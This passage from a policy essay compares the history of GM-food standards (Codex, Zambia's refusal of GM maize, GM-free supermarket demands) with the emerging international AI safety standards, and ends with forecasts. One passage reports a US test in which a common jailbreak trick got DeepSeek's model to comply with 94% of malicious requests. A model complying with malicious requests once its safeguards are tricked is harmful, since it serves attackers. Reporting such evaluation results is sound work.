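VOA's *WHO Hopes Guidelines Will End GM Controversy* (2003) reported that the WHO's head of food safety hoped the guidelines would reduce the controversy. They had little chance of doing so, because the dispute was about the marketing decision that Randell left to each country. American and European regulators were already asking companies for similar evidence, so the guidelines mostly recorded what they had in common. Two months later the EU adopted its strict labelling law.

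Codex had more trouble agreeing on rules that would affect what companies did after an assessment. In an earlier round of talks, European governments wanted a system for tracing GM ingredients from their origin to the consumer. Others feared the cost, and this was the only point the negotiators could not agree on, according to UN News' *UN agencies report progress in work on worldwide standards for biotech foods*. The 2003 guidelines include tracing for recalling products and monitoring them after sale.

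The Codex committee worked on GM labelling for around twenty years. FoodIngredientsFirst's *Codex Abandons Definition and Labelling Work on GMOs* describes one group of governments that wanted a label on any food made with genetic engineering, and another that wanted one only if GM material remained in the final product. In 2011 the committee gave up on new rules and compiled passages from existing Codex texts. The United States dropped its objections and the compilation passed.

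Both sides then said the text supported their position. In Consumer Reports' *US ends opposition to GM labeling guidelines*, campaigners said that countries could now require GM labels without fear of a WTO challenge. According to AOCS's *EU approves food labeling rules*, an American official told reporters that the text merely confirmed that GM foods were not necessarily different from others, and the administration still opposed mandatory labels. The campaigners' claim was too strong, because a government gets legal protection by conforming to an international standard, and this text did not endorse any particular way of labelling.

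### Why agreement stopped at testing

Even on testing, the agreement was narrower than it looks. The Codex guidelines gave the two sides a common method for assessing food safety, but they leave out the environment, which was behind many of Europe's objections. The Cartagena Protocol covers the environment and includes a method for assessing risks to it, but the largest exporter never joined. The two sides also disagreed about how much doubt a government could act on after the tests were done.

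In a 2007 Cato Unbound essay summarising his book *All Politics Is Global*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that governments with very large markets write the world's rules. If the United States and the EU agree, other countries follow. If they disagree, each promotes its own rules in the international body most likely to adopt them, and the result is "rival standards".

Drezner expects disagreement to last where changing the rules would be expensive for people who cannot easily leave their business, such as farmers. By contrast, the two powers coordinated tougher financial standards after the crises of the 1990s because both expected to gain. Disagreement can also produce a standard too vague to enforce, according to a review for the Carnegie Council. The Codex labelling text is an example.

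In *The Interaction of International and Domestic Law* (Opinio Juris, 2010), a summary of their book *When Cooperation Fails*, Mark Pollack and Gregory Shaffer put more weight on how the negotiations worked. Officials from both sides met for years, hoping to reason their way to a common policy. Such talks need unusual conditions, and they rarely succeed once a subject is politically charged and one side would bear most of the burden of changing.

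Pollack and Shaffer also found that binding and voluntary rules could undermine each other. Codex had been a fairly technical body, but once its texts could affect a trade case, governments fought over them as if they were treaties. The WTO's judges had to work with an environmental treaty that took a different approach. More international law gave each side more places to defend its position.

This account fits the labelling talks better than Drezner's theory because it explains why delegates spent two decades on a voluntary text. Drezner's theory is more useful for judging whether agreement was possible at all. Both imply that a standard for AI will be easiest to write while nothing depends on it.

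### Zambia's maize and Kenya's tea

In 2002 drought left nearly three million Zambians short of food. The United States offered maize that contained GM varieties, and President Levy Mwanawasa called it "poison". Zambia sent scientists to South Africa, Europe and the United States to study the question. In October the government refused the maize, citing scientific uncertainty, according to the BBC's *Famine-hit Zambia rejects GM food aid* (2002).

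Zambia's reasons for refusing GM maize are still disputed. *Feeding the famine* (Zerbe, 2004) describes how the refusal drew southern Africa into the American and European dispute over GM trade, and fear of losing European customers may have played a part. British supermarkets had called a Zambian company that grew organic baby corn to warn that its sales were at risk if GM maize came in, according to a University of Pittsburgh summary of a book by Robert Paarlberg. In *Zambia's GM food fear traced to UK* (Coghlan, 2003), one of the Zambian scientists said the main reason was that the British Medical Association had expressed doubts about the safety of GM food. The association dropped its objections the following year.

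Other countries in the region accepted the maize if it was milled first, so that farmers could not plant the kernels. Milling would also have removed most of the risk to Zambia's exports. Zambia refused even milled maize, which suggests that fears about health mattered as well as trade.

The trade at risk was small by one measure. Paarlberg (2006), in *Are genetically modified (GM) crops a commercial risk for Africa?*, counted exports that a nervous buyer might suspect of being GM, including meat and honey. Zambia exported about $5 million of these goods in 2003, out of $119 million in total farm exports, and only 4% of the $5 million, or roughly $200,000, went to Europe.

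European importers even asked Kenya for certificates that its tea was GM-free, although nobody grows GM tea. *GM-free private standards and their effects on biosafety decision-making in developing countries* (Gruère and Sengupta, 2009) includes this among 29 cases from 21 countries. After GM papaya escaped from a trial in Thailand in 2004, European supermarkets asked for assurances, and the government banned field trials of all GM crops. Vietnam avoided GM rice after a French supermarket wrote to warn that exports would suffer.

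Gruère and Sengupta consider many of these decisions irrational, because governments forgot that they had other customers and that farmers could keep GM and ordinary crops apart. That may be too harsh, since an exporter who has seen a buyer demand a certificate for tea has some reason to fear losing sales of green beans. Their evidence also comes partly from press reports, and in several cases they found no visible link to a European company. Where there was a link, local exporters usually spoke to the government on the supermarket's behalf.

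The rest of the world fell into three groups, although Drezner describes a split between only American and European rules. Argentina and Canada sided with the United States, and Norway and Switzerland with the EU. Bernauer places Australia, Brazil, China, India, Japan and several others in between, with stricter approvals than the United States and, in many cases, compulsory labels. Some of these countries, especially Brazil, later grew GM crops on a huge scale.

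### Who is writing AI safety standards?

Many more bodies are working on AI than ever worked on GM food, and few of them can oblige a developer to do anything.

The European standards have the most legal force. Once the EU has published the reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act it covers. The Commission asked Europe's standards organisations for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission has not yet asked for any standards on general-purpose models.

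The world's main standards organisations, ISO and IEC, have a joint committee on AI whose members include the United States, China and most of Europe. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. Companies can pay an auditor to certify that they follow it, and several frontier developers have done so. The EU decided it needed more than the international standards. The Commission's research centre explained in 2024 that they treat risk mainly as a threat to the organisation's own goals, whereas the AI Act is about harm to other people. American and European companies can therefore follow the same international standard and still face different legal tests.

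Government testers cooperate through a network that ten members founded in November 2024: the United States, the EU, Britain, France, Japan, Canada, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. They have run joint tests of the same models, partly to find out how much small differences in method change the results. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety" and lists activities that governments with different policies could still do together.

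The International AI Safety Report summarises the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm, but makes no policy recommendations. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. The United States backed the first edition in January 2025 but declined to back the second in February 2026, which China and the EU backed.

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written the first binding treaty on AI. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it the day it opened for signature in September 2024. Governments that ratify it must make sure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they may exempt national security and choose how to deal with private companies. The treaty sets no tests for frontier models.

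At the UN, governments agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. The panel's reports are to be "non-prescriptive". The United States still objected, and in February 2026 it and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against the list of experts, which passed with 117 votes.

China supports the UN's role and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. It also has its own voluntary safety framework. The second version, from September 2025, covers the risks that people will use AI to make weapons or lose control of it, so Chinese officials and Western developers at least list some of the same dangers.

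| Standard or body | Who takes part | What it binds | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European harmonised standards | European standards bodies; companies through national committees | Nobody directly, but they help prove compliance with the AI Act | No vote | No vote |
| ISO/IEC committee | National standards bodies | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts a standard | Yes | Yes |
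| Network of government testers | Ten founding members | Nobody | Yes | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Experts; about 30 countries nominate advisers | Nobody | Backed the first edition only | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention | Governments in and beyond Europe | Governments that ratify it | Signed in 2024 | No |
| UN panel and dialogue | All UN members | Nobody | Opposed the panel | Yes |
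| Chinese-led organisation | Proposed by China | Nobody so far | No | Yes |

The forum shopping that Pollack and Shaffer describe is easy to see in AI governance. The EU writes its own standards, China prefers bodies in which developing countries have many votes, and the United States takes part in technical groups but avoids anything labelled global governance. The largest difference from the crop talks is that no two powers could now settle the matter alone. Even if the United States and the EU agreed on every test, China would still have its own developers and a market of 1.4 billion people.

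### What the Code of Practice leaves to companies

The EU's Code of Practice is the most detailed international text on frontier safety that companies have accepted. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models.

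A developer that signs the safety chapter promises to assess four dangers in particular: weapons capable of mass casualties, large cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of control over the model. It must describe in advance the levels of risk it will look for and what it will do if the model reaches each one. In most cases, it must also let outside evaluators test the model.

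The first list of signatories to the code, which the Commission published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the law. No Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, and must find their own way to show that they do.

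Signing the code gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. The Commission treats the code as a practical way to comply, but the European Parliament points out that only a harmonised standard brings a legal presumption of compliance. The lower legal stakes may be one reason the drafting went fairly smoothly. The Codex talks became more bitter once a text could decide a court case, and the same could happen when the Commission eventually asks for standards on general-purpose models.

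Nobody has settled how much risk is acceptable, and the code openly leaves that decision to developers, who must justify it. If Heron, the fictional model that is good at hacking, completed 40% of a set of simulated attacks without help, two signatories could run that test in the same way and reach opposite decisions about release while both following the code.

### Did the Brussels effect reach frontier AI?

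The Brussels effect spreads EU rules when companies find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere. In August 2022, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast that parts of the planned AI Act would probably have this effect. They expected it to be strongest for large American companies selling high-risk systems.

Their most useful idea is that the reach of a European rule depends on how early a company has to separate the European version of a product from the others. If a rule affects how the company gathers data or trains a model, separate versions mean doing the most expensive work twice, so the company is likely to follow the European rule everywhere. If the rule requires only a notice on the screen, the company can add it only in Europe.

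The forecast came three months before ChatGPT, and its main subject, the high-risk duties, cannot be tested until they start in December 2027. Opinion has moved against it. At a conference in June 2026, Joseph Dunne of George Washington University said the AI Act was unlikely to repeat the effect. Andreas Jungherr of the University of Bamberg called the whole idea "Brussels fan fiction" (Gundani-Charumbira 2026, *How Wide is the Atlantic?*).

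What companies have done so far supports neither the forecast nor the joke completely. They generally ship the same model on both sides of the Atlantic. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and America on the same day in August 2025. Products and features built on models often arrive late:

- Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 and to the EU in July, after the Irish data protection authority asked for more information.
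- OpenAI's video generator Sora reached Americans in December 2024 and the EU almost three months later.
- Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones until spring 2025, blaming the EU's competition rules.
- Meta's licence for Llama 4, which it released in April 2025, withheld the right to use the models from companies based in the EU, though not from people using products built on them.

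All four cases came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Privacy and competition law explain at least two of them, and companies sometimes delay a launch for their own reasons and let a regulator take the blame. The cases still show that an AI company can serve Europe later or differently at little cost.

Copyright is the strongest candidate for a Brussels effect. The AI Act requires a developer to respect publishers' requests to keep their work out of training data, wherever the training takes place. A company that trains Heron once for the whole world would have to leave that work out for users everywhere. The public summary of training data also benefits readers outside Europe, since anyone can look it up.

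It is harder to attribute developers' safety practices to the EU. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frontier safety policies before the code existed, and California now requires one too. A developer that writes a single policy worldwide may be following the EU, California or its own earlier practice. Better evidence of EU influence would be a safeguard that a company added because the AI Office asked for it and then kept in the American version. Much of what developers tell the AI Office is confidential, so outsiders may not learn of such a case.

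The EU has had some influence on other legislatures. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts special duties on "high-impact" uses, which closely resemble the EU's high-risk ones. But its threshold for the most powerful models is the same as California's, 10^26 operations. Japan passed a law in 2025 that mainly promotes AI and contains no fines. As with GM food, countries in the middle are mixing rules from both sides.

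The AI Act can also reach companies abroad through their customers. It covers systems whose output people use in the EU. From December 2027, a firm in Nairobi that ranks job applicants for a German employer will need a compliant tool even if Kenya has no such law. The German employer might also ask for paperwork the Act does not require, as tea buyers did.

### Chinese models that anyone can download

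African and Asian governments worried that they might lose buyers if they grew GM crops. With AI, most countries are buyers, so they care about whose models they can get. Chinese developers are well placed to supply them because they let people download many of their best models, run them on their own computers and change them, usually for free.

A study by MIT and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American models. That November, Singapore's national AI programme, which had previously used Meta's Llama, chose Alibaba's Qwen as the basis for its new South-East Asian language model. Singapore is a founding member of the network of government testers, so a country can share Western testing methods and still build on a Chinese model.

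These models weaken both American and European controls on AI. The US government can use export controls to stop an American company from offering a model abroad, but that achieves less if a similar Chinese model is already on thousands of computers. The Commission could act against a Chinese developer that offered its model in the EU, but it could not retrieve copies already downloaded.

Safeguards also vary. In September 2025 the US government's testing centre reported that, when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The US government wants people to buy American, so the result would be more persuasive if Singapore or the EU repeated the test, which is a practical use for common methods. A ministry in Nairobi choosing a model could then rely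 on results confirmed by testers in several countries, much as Randell hoped that countries would share assessments of GM maize.

### Four predictions

**Testing methods will converge first.** American and European government testers will probably have published a common method for measuring at least one dangerous ability, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, by the end of 2028. The odds seem about three in four. The testers already work in the same network, and developers, like drug companies before them, would much prefer to run one set of tests. China is much less likely to have a formal role in that work by then, with perhaps a one in five chance. If the United States left the network, or the AI Office regularly rejected tests that American officials had accepted for the same danger, the comparison with Codex would have been misleading.

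**Regulators will agree on a common form for incident reports before they agree on a deadline.** The Code of Practice gives developers between two and 15 days to report, depending on the harm, while California and New York set their own deadlines. Legislators chose those limits separately and have little reason to reopen them. A common form is easier to agree on, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, proposed one in 2025. There is a slightly better than even chance that at least one authority on each side will accept the same form by the end of 2028. If the two sides agreed that one report satisfied both, they would be converging faster than the crop dispute suggests. The forecast of a common form would fail if Washington classified most reports and stopped sharing them.

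**Governments will not agree on when a model is too dangerous to release.** At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable, with each choosing its own limits. The EU's code takes the same approach, and the American test is classified. The chance that the United States and the EU will adopt the same binding limit by the end of 2029 is probably below one in ten. A serious accident could change that quickly. So could a case in which both governments held back the same model within a few weeks because of the same test result. They would then have a common threshold in practice, whatever their laws said.

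**Legal consequences will differ most, but will rarely keep a model out of one market for long.** Suppose testers on both sides agree that Heron can break into a power company's network. The AI Office would probably demand better safeguards and might fine the developer. American officials might ask for a delay or impose export controls, without a fine. The developer would have strong reason to fix the problem once and sell the repaired model in both places. There is perhaps a 15% chance that, by the end of 2029, a government order will keep a leading model out of either the EU or the United States for more than a year while the public in the other can use it. One such order would be strong evidence against this forecast, and a second would suggest that AI regulation was splitting the way crop rules did. A company's own decision to skip Europe should not count, even if the company blames the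 AI Act.
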